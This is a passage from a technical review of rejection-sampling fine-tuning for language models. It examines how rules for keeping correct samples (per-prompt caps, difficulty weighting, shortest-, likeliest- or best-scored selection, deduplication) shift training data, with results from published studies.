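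The imbalance under keep-all may not be a fault. The average update from one correct completion follows the gradient of log s, and multiplying it by the expected number of correct completions, K × s, gives K times the gradient of s. On the first training step, keep-all therefore optimizes plain accuracy, while keep-one departs from that objective. The 7.2 easy examples have less influence than their number suggests, because their updates nearly cancel on average when the model is almost always right. This argument no longer holds after the first few steps, and most of the remaining training goes to prompts the model has already mastered. Experiments are needed to tell whether this does any harm.

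### A cap on software agents' successes

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of a cap on samples per prompt. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 real programming issues from 11 Python projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. The experiment used an easier subset of 230 tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder series. The model attempted each task 30 times at temperature 1.0. Pan and colleagues then capped the number of successful attempts kept per task, preferring those that took fewer rounds of interaction. They tested the trained models on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, which come from other projects.

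| Cap per task | Training examples | Test tasks solved | Attempts that changed no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 7.0% | 56.3% |
| 1 | 36 | 9.0% | 37.3% |
| 2 | 62 | 9.7% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 82 | 7.7% | 43.7% |
| None | 172 | 9.3% | 30.7% |

Most of the uncapped data came from a small share of the tasks. A cap of 1 yields 36 examples, so the model solved only 36 of the 230 tasks at least once. Raising the cap to 2 adds 26 examples, and raising it to 3 adds another 20, so 20 tasks had three or more successes. Those 20 tasks supplied 150 of the 172 uncapped examples, or 87%.

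Pan and colleagues conclude that a low cap leaves too little data, a high cap skews the data towards easy tasks, and a cap of 2 is a good balance. The scores are too close to support this. The best and worst caps differ by only six test tasks out of 300, and a cap of 3 did worse than no cap, which doesn't fit a smooth trade-off. The caps are also harder to compare because the selection rule prefers attempts with fewer rounds, so a tighter cap selects more strongly for short attempts. A safer conclusion is that 62 examples trained the model about as well as 172 did.

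A second experiment in the same paper separates the number of examples from the number of tasks. The dataset had 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering 294 tasks. Pan and colleagues compared random subsets of all 491 with subsets that had one random success per task. At equal sizes, the two performed about the same. The full set of 491 did better than the 294 left after keeping one per task, which they attributed to its size. So a second success on the same task still seems worth keeping when data is this scarce.

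### How researchers found the easy-prompt bias

In 2023, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 correct completions from 32 draws per prompt, a cap that affects prompts with a pass rate above roughly 0.3. Under this cap, the three example prompts would contribute 46%, 46% and 7% of the kept samples, so the hard prompt would still contribute only about a sixth as many as either of the others.

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the bias in a popular training set, MetaMathQA. Its creators had sampled GPT-3.5's answers to the training problems in MATH, which human annotators have sorted into five levels of difficulty. Level 5 is the largest group, but its solutions made up only 10.5% of the samples, and 51.1% of Level 5 problems had no correct solution.

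They then built datasets that correct the bias by changing how much the model samples. In the uniform version, the model samples each problem until it has 40 correct solutions. In the difficulty-weighted version, the target is proportional to the problem's failure rate, up to 192 solutions. Difficulty weighting would give the three example prompts shares of about 6%, 32% and 61%, nearly the reverse of the keep-all shares. It would also need about 21, 192 and 3,650 samples, so nearly all the computation would go to the hard prompt.

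The comparison is fair because all three datasets had about 590,000 examples. DeepSeekMath-7B-RL wrote all the solutions, and Tong and colleagues trained four other models on them. These models therefore learned from another model's outputs rather than their own, but the question of how to weight the prompts is the same. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model trained | Equal draws per problem | Equal correct solutions per problem | More solutions for harder problems |
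|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained 4.5 points from the difficulty-weighted data and the two stronger ones about 1 point. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case new problems would help more than new solutions. But on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark, all four models scored 0.6 to 1.4 points lower with difficulty-weighted data than with equal draws.

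Tong and colleagues tested the effect of giving every problem at least one solution. In the dataset with equal draws, this did little for accuracy on MATH. In a small difficulty-weighted dataset that had left out many easy problems, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 8 points when they gave each easy problem one solution. One example may therefore be enough for an easy prompt but too few for a hard one. If so, the first-correct rule stops easy prompts from dominating but leaves hard prompts with too few examples, because it never keeps more than one per prompt.

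The bias can also build up over several rounds. Ding, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling*, call it "tail narrowing" when hard problems and unusual solutions gradually disappear from the data. They fine-tuned four models on human-written solutions and then on the models' own correct ones. Accuracy rose mostly in the early rounds and stopped rising after the third. When they sampled only one or two solutions per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than after training on the human solutions.

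Ding and colleagues also tried adding a human-written solution for every problem the model had failed to solve. Accuracy improved regardless of the number of draws, which suggests that the lack of hard problems was part of what had limited it. But the human solutions also added new information, so this doesn't cleanly test the effect of balance. Their evidence that the imbalance grows with each round is weaker. They found that the self-generated solutions were shorter, more predictable and more concentrated on easier problems than the original human ones, but some of that difference may come from how models and people write.

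### Dropping easy prompts and sampling hard ones more

A common remedy is to discard prompts that the model always solves. *ChatGLM-Math* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew five to ten responses per question and kept the correct ones only if the question also had an incorrect one. *SlimSearcher* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar filter to agents that research questions on the web. It ran every question four times, dropped those with zero or four successes, and kept the most efficient successful run for each remaining question.

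The filter is imprecise because it relies on only a few draws. A prompt with pass rate s survives K draws with probability 1 − s^K − (1 − s)^K. With eight draws, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of being dropped because the model solves it every time. If the developer keeps one completion from each surviving prompt, the three example prompts get shares of 30%, 52% and 18%. Prompts of middling difficulty gain the most.

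In *Aryabhata*, Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma (2025) kept only some of the easy prompts instead of removing them all. For Aryabhata, a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics section of an Indian university entrance exam, they sampled four solutions to each of about 130,000 questions. The model solved 67,247 questions all four times, and its solutions to those questions made up 80% of all correct solutions. Keeping only a tenth of them would cut that share to about 29%. This seems safer than dropping them all, because keeping one example per easy problem helped GSM8K scores in DART-Math.

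Rastogi and colleagues also ordered the data by pass rate. The model trained first on questions it had solved in all four attempts, then on those it had solved three times, twice and once. This ordering, known as a curriculum, changes when the model sees each example but not how often. The researchers say it stabilises early training and improves results on harder problems. Their published scores compare the finished model with other models, so they don't show how much the ordering or the thinning contributed.

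The other remedy is to spend more of the sampling budget on hard prompts, as DART-Math does. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that operates a desktop computer, where each attempt takes dozens of steps and a lot of compute. It sets a series of increasing budgets, each with a lower required success rate than the last, and gives each task the smallest budget at which the agent meets the required rate.

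Suppose, for illustration, that the budgets are 4, 16 and 64 attempts and the required success rates are 75%, 40% and 5%. Sampling will normally stop at 4 attempts for a task with a pass rate of 0.9 and usually by 16 for one at 0.5, but it will go on to 64 for one at 0.05. If it stops at exactly those points, the tasks yield 3.6, 8 and 3.2 successes on average, or 24%, 54% and 22% of the total. The developer gets a fairly balanced dataset from 84 attempts without discarding any successes. A stopping rule that depends only on the number of successes doesn't distort the mix of solutions within a task, for the same reason that the first-correct rule doesn't.

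The RFT stage with this budget rule raised success on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, by 3.1 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 3.7 points for a 72-billion-parameter one. Xue and colleagues did not test the budget rule separately from the rest of the stage. In another experiment, they ran three rounds of RFT on the larger model, with 20,000, 226,000 and 1 million examples, and measured gains over the starting model of 2.6, 6.8 and 8.1 points. The last, roughly fourfold increase in data therefore added only 1.3 points.

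### Prompts that the model never solves

In the Aryabhata data, 31,470 questions (24%) had no correct solution in four samples, and Rastogi and colleagues set them aside for reinforcement learning. In the SWE-Gym experiment, the 7-billion-parameter model failed all thirty attempts at 194 of the 230 tasks.

Some of these prompts failed only by chance. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 fails five times in a row 77% of the time, but more samples would eventually include a correct answer. Tong and colleagues found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL could correctly answer over 99% of a set of 500 MATH test problems given enough tries. But extra samples soon help less. For their weakest model, Llama2-7B, Ding and colleagues drew more samples for every problem it solved less than half the time. Drawing up to 64 more raised coverage from 53% to 77%, while drawing up to 128 raised it only to 81% and brought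 the total to seven times as many samples as the original eight per problem.

The alternative is to help the model, then leave the help out of the training data. STaR did this by showing the model the right answer, and *FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) does it for programming agents with advice drawn from failed attempts. The paper used a strong agent based on Kimi K2.6, which failed all five attempts on 832 (35%) of 2,401 tasks from SWE-Gym.

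For each failed task, the agent examines its failed attempts, the test output and the human programmers' actual fix. It then writes a short guide, which Lv and colleagues call a skill. The guide explains when it applies, what constraints a correct fix must meet, what pitfalls are common, and how to investigate the problem. A second model, GPT-5.4, rejects guides that would let a reader reconstruct the fix. The agent then gets five more attempts with the guide in its instructions. Lv and colleagues keep the first success, delete the guide from the text, and add the result to the training data for a smaller model.

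They compared this with five more attempts without help, and with five more using a task-specific hint. All three methods added at most one success per task to the same original dataset. The accuracy column shows results for a 4-billion-parameter student model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming issues.

| Training data | Failed tasks recovered | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original successes only | none | 59.6% |
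| Plus five more unaided attempts | 119 (14.3%) | 63.0% |
| Plus five attempts with a specific hint | 352 (42.3%) | 63.8% |
| Plus five attempts with a general guide | 218 (26.2%) | 66.2% |

The hints recovered the most tasks, but the guides produced the better student. Lv and colleagues think the guided attempts show a method of investigation that the student can use elsewhere, whereas a hint mainly helps with one bug. In a separate test using guidance written for a different task in the same project, the guides kept 59% of their effect and the hints 21%, which supports this explanation.

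The advantage of guides over plain extra sampling is less certain. With a 9-billion-parameter student, guides beat it by only 0.8 points, or four tasks. On a benchmark covering several programming languages, the two methods tied at both model sizes. Including the hard tasks helped more consistently. Adding just 119 successes from unaided extra attempts improved the student in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 3.4 points.

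The method also depends on human fixes, which not every developer has. When the agent couldn't see them, the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy dropped from 66.2% to 64.2%. A much stronger model wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could recover its own failures equally well.

### Are the successes on hard prompts worth having?

A reasonable argument against putting extra effort into hard prompts is that a completion can pass the check by luck, with a right answer from wrong reasoning, and such false positives make up a larger share of the successes when real ones are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts at any prompt pass by luck. About 1 success in 90 is then false at a pass rate of 0.9, compared with 1 in 5 at a pass rate of 0.05. For the three example prompts, the share of false positives in the dataset would be about 2% under keep-all, 4% under keep-one, and 13%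 under DART-Math's difficulty weighting. If the answer key is wrong, sampling until a completion passes always produces a bad example.

Some results fit this worry. When Ding and colleagues raised the limit on redraws from 64 to 128, two of their four models got much worse on MATH, the hardest of the three benchmarks they trained for. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 33.1% to 25.8% and Llama3-8B from 14.4% to 9.7%, although coverage had risen slightly. The test has 5,000 problems, too many for the choice of questions to explain drops of that size. The cause could be unsound reasoning in the additional solutions, which Ding and colleagues did not check for, or an unlucky training run.

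They also found that coverage poorly predicts how useful the data is for training. Showing Llama2-7B the correct answer raised coverage to 99%, and the trained model averaged 23.4% on the three benchmarks. Giving it the first steps of a human solution and letting it finish raised coverage to only 82%, but the trained model averaged 25.9%. A model shown the answer can work backwards to it without a valid argument, while one given correct first steps still has to find the rest. Lv and colleagues' experiment with hints and guides shows the same pattern.

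However, giving hard prompts extra weight has usually improved accuracy in practice. DART-Math accepted any solution with the right final answer, and its difficulty-weighted data still outperformed the same amount of ordinary data on average for all four models. Lv and colleagues also kept the dataset size fixed. When they replaced some of the original successes with an equal number of recovered ones, the 4-billion-parameter student's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 63.8%. The guides may account for part of that gain, but it can't be due to having more data.

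However, it is hard to get a mathematical answer right or pass software tests by accident. On multiple-choice questions, where guessing often works, the same weighting could fill a dataset with lucky guesses. Limiting the draws per prompt reduces this risk as well as the computing needed, because a prompt that passes only once in several hundred attempts is the most likely to have passed by luck or to have a faulty answer key. Tong and colleagues set a high limit. Drawing the roughly 150 million samples for their datasets took 160 days on one A100 graphics processor. They suggest that covering only 85% or 90% of the problems would have taken much less computing and might have worked almost as well.

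## What happens when the shortest, likeliest or best-scored correct sample is kept?

A developer who keeps only the top-ranked correct completion for each prompt deliberately changes the mix of solutions in the dataset. Keeping the shortest has the best evidence. In two experiments on models' own solutions, it shortened the trained models' outputs by about 12% and 34% with almost no change in accuracy, although the model with the larger reduction seems to have solved fewer of the longest problems. There is much less evidence on keeping the likeliest solution, and it is discouraging. Keeping the best-scored solution makes whatever traits happen to raise the score more common in the dataset.

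### How ranking changes the mix

Suppose a prompt has n correct completions, each an independent draw from the correct-only distribution p+, and no two have the same length. The shortest-correct rule keeps a particular completion y if one of the n draws is y and the other n − 1 are all longer. This gives

P(keep y) = n × p+(y) × G(y)^(n−1),

where G(y) is the share of correct completions, under p+, that are longer than y. A random pick would keep y with probability p+(y), so ranking multiplies that by n × G(y)^(n−1). With eight correct completions, the multiplier is nearly 8 for the very shortest solutions and 1/16 for one of median length. The formula works for any ranking if G(y) stands for the share of correct completions that rank below y.

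On average, the shortest of n correct completions lies at the 1/(n + 1) quantile of the length distribution for correct completions. That is the median for one completion, the 33rd percentile for two and the 11th for eight. In an invented example where a problem's correct solutions are spread evenly between 100 and 300 tokens, a random one averages 200 tokens, the shortest of two 167, the shortest of four 140, the shortest of eight 122 and the shortest of sixteen 112. A larger sampling budget always strengthens the preference for short solutions, but in this example each doubling shortens the kept solution by less than the one before.

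Like selection by finishing order, these rules select most strongly on easy prompts, because those have the most correct completions to choose from. This table shows the kept solution's average percentile among all correct solutions to the same prompt. An unbiased rule would average the 50th percentile.

| Pass rate | Shortest correct of 8 draws | Shortest correct of 32 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12th | 3rd |
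| 0.5 | 22nd | 6th |
| 0.05 | 47th | 37th |

Selecting by length also selects for any trait correlated with length. In the bakery problem, 60% of the model's correct solutions used multiplication, 20% used repeated addition and 20% counted tray by tray. If the multiplication solutions are always the shortest and the tray-by-tray ones always the longest, keeping the shortest of five correct completions yields a multiplication solution 99% of the time and a tray-by-tray one about once in 3,000 prompts.

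Real solutions vary enough in length that keeping the shortest correct one matters even with a few samples. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) compares correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1 to the same problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The shorter of two solutions averaged 1,410 tokens, 11.8% fewer than the 1,598 for a random one. The shortest of three averaged 16.3% fewer tokens than a random one.

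### Training on the shortest solutions

In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on its own shortest solutions would write shorter ones. They used five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none of which produced the very long reasoning of models like DeepSeek-R1. Each model attempted every training problem 16 times, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its shortest correct solution to each problem. They ranked solutions within each problem because taking the shortest solutions overall would have filled the dataset with easy problems.

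To get shorter samples to choose from, they also put eight concise worked examples by GPT-4o before each problem, drew 16 more solutions, and kept the shortest correct one of all 32. The model being trained still wrote every solution in the dataset. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on solutions written by GPT-4o or by people. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Training solutions | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens |
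|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 78.1% | 242 | 46.4% | 480 |
| Own, shortest of 16 | 77.1% | 214 | 47.6% | 433 |
| Own, shortest of 32, half with concise examples | 75.9% | 153 | 47.4% | 364 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 76.4% | 156 | 40.4% | 400 |
| Written by people | 65.7% | 128 | 33.9% | 244 |

Plain shortest-of-16 selection cut output length by about 12% on average and left accuracy almost unchanged. Adding the concise examples raised the cut to 30% but lowered GSM8K accuracy by about two points. GPT-4o's solutions did just as well as the models' own on GSM8K, but on MATH they lowered accuracy by six points and still led to longer outputs than the models' own concise solutions did.

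Sampling more is an inefficient way to get shorter solutions. Munkhbat and colleagues found that the reduction in length grew with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each further cut of the same size required doubling that number. Showing the model human-written examples shortened its solutions more than taking the shortest of 256 ordinary ones.

The text that disappeared was mostly padding. In one example, the question was how many bolts of fiber a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote out a plan, restated the given amounts and numbered its steps. After fine-tuning on concise examples, it did the same two calculations in a few short sentences.

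Solutions to easy problems shortened the most, by 20% to 40% at the two lowest difficulty levels of MATH. Munkhbat and colleagues interpret this as evidence that those solutions had contained the most unnecessary text. Keeping the shortest correct sample would produce some of this pattern anyway, because easy problems have more correct samples to choose from.

Developers have also applied the shortest-correct rule to larger systems and other tasks. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes several ways to transfer the abilities of a model that reasons at length to one that answers briefly. One is to sample each question eight times and fine-tune on the shortest correct response. Another is to use that response as the preferred one in preference training, paired with either a longer wrong response or a correct one at least 1.5 times as long. The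 model thus learns to avoid wordy correct solutions as well as wrong ones. The finished short-reasoning model combines several techniques, including reinforcement learning, so its benchmark scores don't isolate the effect of selecting the shortest correct response.

*SAFE-QAQ* (2026) applies the rule to a model that detects fraud from audio and text. It weights each correct sample by 1/(1 + length) and keeps the one with the highest weight, which is the shortest. Drawing a sample in proportion to these weights would have favored short solutions less strongly. A solution half as long as another would be about twice as likely to enter the dataset, but longer ones would still appear.

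### What long-reasoning models stop writing

The most careful measurement comes from Lorup's work on Concise-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B. In each of two rounds, he kept the two shortest correct solutions from the model's four attempts at each of about 3,000 problems. In about 9% of the training examples, the model instead read its four attempts and worked out the answer again.

On 8,983 test problems, Concise-9B wrote 34% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 82.0%, compared with the original's 82.2%. To find out which reasoning had been cut, Lorup interrupted both models every 2,048 tokens and made them answer immediately. He counted an answer as fixed once every later forced answer matched the final one. On 3,551 of the problems, the original model wrote an average of 5,137 tokens of reasoning before that point and 7,506 after it. Training cut the first part by 12% and the second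 by 51%, so 86% of the reduction came from reasoning after the answer was fixed.

Cutting this text off without training is harder, because nobody knows while the model is writing whether its answer will change. When Lorup stopped the original model as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, its score fell by 2.4 to 9.2 points, depending on the problem set.

Concise-9B is weaker than the original model on problems that need very long solutions. When both models could generate up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hardest problems. The 95% interval runs from 1 to 49, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Fifteen of the 25 were among the 279 competition problems, where the original model sometimes found the answer after more than 32,000 tokens. The training data contained no such long solutions because Lorup had limited its samples to about 8,000 tokens.

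How much the recipe shortens a model's output depends on how wordy the model is to begin with. It cut the output of Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model from another developer, by only 1% to 4%. Olmo already used 9,800 tokens per problem on a test suite where Qwen3.5-9B used 16,000. Lorup points out that the method can only choose among the model's own solutions, so the spread in their lengths limits how much it can cut.

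It is less clear how much of the shortening in these experiments comes from the ranking itself. Correct solutions tend to be shorter than wrong ones, so training on random correct solutions might also shorten a model's output. Munkhbat and colleagues and Lorup mainly compare their trained models with the untrained ones, which doesn't separate the two effects. The ranking for Concise-9B was also fairly mild. Even when all four samples were correct, the two Lorup kept were on average at the 30th percentile of length, and with two or fewer correct samples there was nothing to rank. The token limit may have caused much of the shortening.

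### Medium-length solutions and long runs

Shorter solutions tend to be correct more often, but this doesn't show that the shortest of several correct solutions is the most useful for training. *Re²* (2026) draws 128 responses per problem and finds that shorter reasoning is more often correct, even among responses to the same problem. Lorup compared pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, and found that the shorter one was right in 60% of 387 pairs.

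Very short reasoning may also reduce accuracy. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at a moderate reasoning length on questions that a model solves only some of the time. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, DeepSeek-R1's solutions were most accurate when the analysis excluded those longer than the median for their difficulty level, and a stricter limit lowered accuracy.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *STOP*, drew four samples for each of 1,000 problems from two small reasoning models and kept a correct one of intermediate length, because they expected the shortest to be trivial and the longest to ramble. Training each model on its own uncut solutions shortened its output by 9.9% on average over three mathematics benchmarks. Munkhbat and colleagues got a similar reduction by keeping the shortest of 16 samples, although with very different models. The *STOP* result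 suggests that training on correct solutions can shorten a model's output even when the selection rule doesn't favour short ones.

Average accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.1%, but almost all of the gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The Llama-based model lost 1.8 points on GSM8K and 5.7 on MATH-500.

Xu and colleagues then removed the text after the answer directly, using a separate model to label the parts of each solution and cutting it off after the first statement of the correct answer. Training on these shortened solutions reduced output by 32.5% and gave an average accuracy of 72.6%. Cutting at a random point gave worse results. On MATH-500, the Qwen-based model scored 81.8% with random cuts and 86.8% with cuts at the answer. Where a solution ends therefore seems to matter more than its length.

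By contrast, after training on full solutions from a teacher, a much larger DeepSeek-R1 model, the Qwen-based model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 87.8% to 27.8%, and its outputs became 75% longer. Part of the damage may come from the training limit of 8,192 tokens, since a model that learns from truncated solutions may not learn to finish its own.

For agents that use tools, some researchers keep the longest runs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching the web. They alternated between RL, with 16 attempts per question, and fine-tuning on successful attempts. For each question, they kept the successful attempt with the most tool calls, then selected the 2,000 of these with the most calls. They wanted to give the model practice in searches with many steps.

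After three rounds, the model scored 76.2% on the kinds of question it had trained on, against 73.8% with RL alone. On three other datasets, it scored 53.7% against 53.2%. Zhang and colleagues report that each of their filters helped, but the comparison with RL tests the whole procedure rather than each filter separately. Keeping the 2,000 runs with the most calls also shifts the dataset toward questions that need many searches.

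Favouring runs with more tool calls can also reward shallow behaviour. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, built three fine-tuning datasets from runs by other systems that could zoom into images or execute code. The tool-using runs had one call in the first dataset, two or three in the second, and four or more in the third. All three had about the same total length, so runs with more calls had less reasoning before each one, averaging 623 tokens in the first dataset and 161 in the third.

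Hu and colleagues then gave the three resulting models identical RL training. Afterwards, the model that had learned from single calls used tools in about 75% of its attempts, while the one that had learned from many calls used them in fewer than 10%. Their final accuracy was similar, at 67.7% and 66.2%. When Hu and colleagues kept only the many-call runs with the most reasoning before each call, accuracy after RL improved on most or all of five benchmarks. This suggests that a developer who wants thorough runs should look at more than the number of calls. It doesn't contradict EvolveSearch, which used the model's own runs and didn't hold their length fixed.

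Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared several rules for selecting among a model's own samples. They gave the selected solution as a hint to a frozen copy of the model, which then predicted the next token at each point in the opening of a wrong solution. Without giving the hint to the model being trained, they trained it to match those predictions. This method is not RFT, because the model never trains on the selected solution as a target.

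With the longest wrong solution, using the shortest correct solution as the hint gave 45.0% on HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, and using the longest correct solution gave 42.8%. The gap is eight correct attempts out of 360, and each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run. With the shortest wrong solution, the order reversed, with 44.2% for the shortest correct solution and 44.4% for the longest. So the experiment gives little reason to think that short correct solutions are better in general.

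### Keeping the likeliest solution

A developer can also rank correct solutions by the probability that the model assigns to them and keep the likeliest. This rule exaggerates the model's existing preferences. Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions, A with a probability of 0.26 and B with 0.24. Picking a correct sample at random keeps A 52% of the time. If the model has drawn five correct samples, the likeliest-correct rule keeps A unless all five are B, so it keeps A 97% of the time. Training then widens A's lead, and the next round samples from the updated model.

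The rule resembles an older method called hard EM, a variant of expectation-maximization. Researchers used it in semantic parsing, where a model translates a question into a small program, such as a database query, and the training data includes only the answer, not the program. If the answer is 3, the right program may look up a number in a table, but a program that counts the table's rows might also happen to return 3. Question answering from documents has a similar problem when the answer appears in several places but only one supports it.

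Ordinary ("soft") EM trains on all the correct solutions, each weighted by its share of the probability the model gives to correct solutions, p(y)/s. These weights form the distribution p+, so the first-correct rule amounts to soft EM with a single sample per prompt. Hard EM puts all the weight on the most likely correct solution.

Keeping only the likeliest correct sample, as hard EM does, can help when many wrong programs happen to produce the right answer. Suppose the proper program has a probability of 0.2 and twenty accidental ones have 0.03 each. Soft EM weights programs by their probability, so the accidental ones, which total 0.6, get 75% of the weight. Hard EM trains only on the proper program. But if the model initially gives one of the accidental programs a slightly higher probability than the proper one, hard EM trains only on that program, and nothing in the training corrects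 the error.

For long written solutions, "likeliest" is also hard to define. A solution's total log-probability falls with every token. If log-probability averages −0.3 per token, a 100-token solution scores −30 and a 200-token solution scores −60. Ranking by the total is therefore close to ranking by length, with the shortest first. The usual remedy is to divide the total by the number of tokens, but the resulting average is also biased.

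Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that ranking by average log-probability favours solutions with long steps. The first token of a step tends to be harder to predict than the ones after it, because it determines where the reasoning goes next. If the first token has a log-probability of −6 and each later one −0.4, a step of 10 tokens averages −0.96 and one of 50 tokens averages −0.51. The longer step scores better only because its first token is averaged with more of the easier ones.

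Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on solutions from other models, not the model's own. Four large reasoning models each wrote five solutions to each of 800 problems, and the researchers used a smaller model's probabilities to select five of the 20 solutions for each problem. After fine-tuning, a 4-billion-parameter base model scored 59.4% on MATH-500 when solutions were selected by average log-probability, and 77.8% when the average left out the first token of each step. With a statistical correction for the share of first tokens instead, it scored 80.0%. Both corrections also improved three other models.

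The candidates included wrong solutions, so some of the gain may come from selecting correct ones more often. The experiment also doesn't show how large the bias is when a model ranks only its own correct solutions. Those should still have hard-to-predict first tokens, but without the differences in style between the four teachers.

Tan and Hong ranked a model's own correct solutions by average log-probability, and their results don't support keeping the likeliest. With the highest-ranked solution as the hint, accuracy was between 42.5% and 42.8%, depending on which wrong solution they paired it with. With the lowest-ranked one, it was 42.8% in all three pairings. Every pairing that selected the correct solution by length did at least as well.

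### Keeping the best-scored solution

A developer could instead keep the correct solution that a reward model scores highest, as RAFT did with unchecked replies. Once an answer key has removed the wrong solutions, differences in layout, tone or length can easily determine which of the remaining ones scores highest. If the people whose judgments trained the reward model liked long, neatly formatted answers, the dataset will contain more of those.

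Choosing the best-scored solution from a larger sample improves quality, but it also selects more strongly for the scorer's quirks. Suppose a solution's score is its true quality plus an unrelated quirk of the scorer, both normally distributed with equal variance. The best-scored of eight correct solutions is then, on average, one standard deviation above the mean in both true quality and the quirk. With 32 correct solutions, both rise to about 1.5 standard deviations.

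A reward model's accuracy at telling right answers from wrong ones doesn't show how large its quirks are. The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* describes manual spot checks in which one reward model judged mathematical answers correctly about 84% of the time, and another, which reasoned before judging, about 98.5%. The second is clearly the better verifier, but its accuracy doesn't show how it would rank two correct solutions.

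Handwritten scores avoid hidden preferences because anyone can read the formula. Munkhbat and colleagues reran an earlier method, Rational Metareasoning, which scores a model's own solutions for both usefulness and length over four rounds of training. The trained models averaged 76.2% on GSM8K with 207 tokens and 47.6% on MATH with 433, about the same as when keeping the shortest correct solution out of 16.

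SlimSearcher, the web-research agent by Xie and colleagues, uses a more elaborate formula. For each question, it finds the fewest tool calls and the fewest tokens among the successful runs. A run that exceeds one of these minimums by a fraction d gets a factor of 2e^(−d)/(1 + e^(−d)), which is 1 at the minimum and 0.54 at twice the minimum. The score is the product of the factors for calls and tokens. Suppose one successful run made 10 calls and wrote 8,000 tokens, another made 20 calls and wrote 4,000, and a third made 12 calls and wrote 5,000. The first two score 0.54 each and the third scores 0.79, so the formula selects the third run, which is fairly close to both minimums.

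Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned one version of a 30-billion-parameter model on the best-scored successful sample for each question and another on an ordinary successful sample, then tested both on four benchmarks. The studies of short solutions lack this control.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, ordinary success | Accuracy, best-scored success | Change in tool calls | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
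| XBench-DeepSearch | 73.0% | 74.0% | −4.5% | +3.3% |
| BrowseComp | 28.7% | 30.9% | −0.8% | +1.0% |
| GAIA | 64.1% | 66.5% | −5.6% | −2.4% |
| HLE | 26.2% | 25.9% | −5.1% | +3.5% |

Selecting for efficiency made the agent only slightly more efficient, and it wrote more text on three of the four benchmarks. The runs it was trained on seem to have come from a different agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch, so the result may not hold when a model is trained on its own successes. Leaving the easiest questions out of the dataset probably also weakened the effect, because those questions have the most successes to rank.

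## Does keeping several different correct solutions improve generalisation?

Keeping one copy of each distinct correct solution trains a model about as well as keeping every correct sample, and it needs far less data. It is less clear whether the variety itself helps the model solve new problems. On grade-school mathematics, distinct solutions beat an equal number of ordinary correct samples by a small margin at most. Training on deliberately varied approaches has brought much larger gains on hard programming problems, but those experiments changed other things besides variety.

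### How deduplication changes the mix

A deduplication rule groups a prompt's correct completions that count as the same solution and keeps one from each group. Suppose a problem has three correct routes, which the model takes with probabilities 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02, so the pass rate is 0.5. First-correct data contains them in the model's own proportions (the distribution p+), which are 80%, 16% and 4%. With deduplication, a route enters the dataset if it turns up at least once. The coverage formula, 1 − (1 − q)^K, gives the probability of this, with the route's probability q in place of the pass rate. With eight draws, the three probabilities are 0.98, 0.49 and 0.15, which add up to an average of 1.62 examples. Dividing each probability by 1.62 gives that route's share of the data.

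| Rule | Route with probability 0.40 | Route with probability 0.08 | Route with probability 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First correct, any budget | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| One of each, 8 draws | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| One of each, 32 draws | 42% | 39% | 20% |
| One of each, 100 draws | 35% | 35% | 30% |

The route the model produces most often is still the most common among the kept solutions, but its lead over the other two shrinks as the sampling budget grows. In the limit, each route makes up a third of the kept solutions.

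The rule also gives more weight to problems with many solution routes, which aren't necessarily the hard ones. This problem supplies 1.62 examples on average, while one with the same pass rate and a single route supplies 1.

A rare route may also be a mistake that happens to reach the right answer. If the route with probability 0.02 is such a mistake, deduplication raises its share from 4% to 9% with eight draws, and to 30% with a hundred.

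How many correct solutions deduplication removes depends on what counts as the same solution. The developer keeps nearly everything if any change of wording makes a solution new, but only one solution per prompt if a matching final answer makes two solutions the same.

### Weighting solutions in the loss

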